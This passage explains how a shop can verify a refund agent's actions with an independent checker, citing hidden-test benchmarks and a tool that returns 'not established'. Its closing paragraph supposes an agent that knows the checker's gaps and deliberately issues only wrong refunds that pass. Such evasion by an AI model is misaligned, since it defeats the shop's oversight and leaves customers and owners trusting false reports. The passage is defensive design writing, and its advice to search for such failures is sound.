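| Check | Wrong refunds that pass | Chance that a refund is wrong after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate program reads the payment company's records | 5% | 0.05% |
| The agent reviews its own reply | 90% | 0.9% |

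The agent's own review barely improves on the 1% that the shop knew already. To do better, the shop has to take the other roles away from the agent:

- The expected effect comes from the customer's request, and the shop stores it before the action where the agent cannot edit it.
- The verifier reads the result with its own login, from records that the agent cannot change.
- The agent cannot alter the verifier or choose which refunds it checks.
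- The shop has tried the check on refunds that it knows to be wrong, and the check rejected them.

Some tests of coding agents already work similarly. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) runs each submission in a clean environment with hidden tests, under rules fixed when the task was written. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also uses hidden tests and keeps their results separate from the agents' claims of success. A shop can hide from its agent which side effects it checks after a 40.00 refund, though not the expected amount.

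An independent verifier must also be able to return "unknown". Loom, a tool for coding agents that Zafar works on, applies this rule to the claim that nothing in a program uses a certain function. Loom's index can miss some uses, so when Loom finds none, it returns "not established". Similarly, a verifier that has read only two of the customer's five orders cannot return "true" for the clause that no other order changed.

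The 5% in the table is based on the assumption that wrong refunds are a random mixture, which is fair for a careless agent. But an agent that works against the check and knows its gaps can choose only wrong refunds that pass. For that agent the 5% becomes 100%, and a passed check is no longer evidence that the refund was right. Random test cases will not reveal this problem, so the shop needs somebody to search for wrong refunds that pass, much as Iyer and Suresh Babu searched for changes that ContractGuard would miss, and to repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool.
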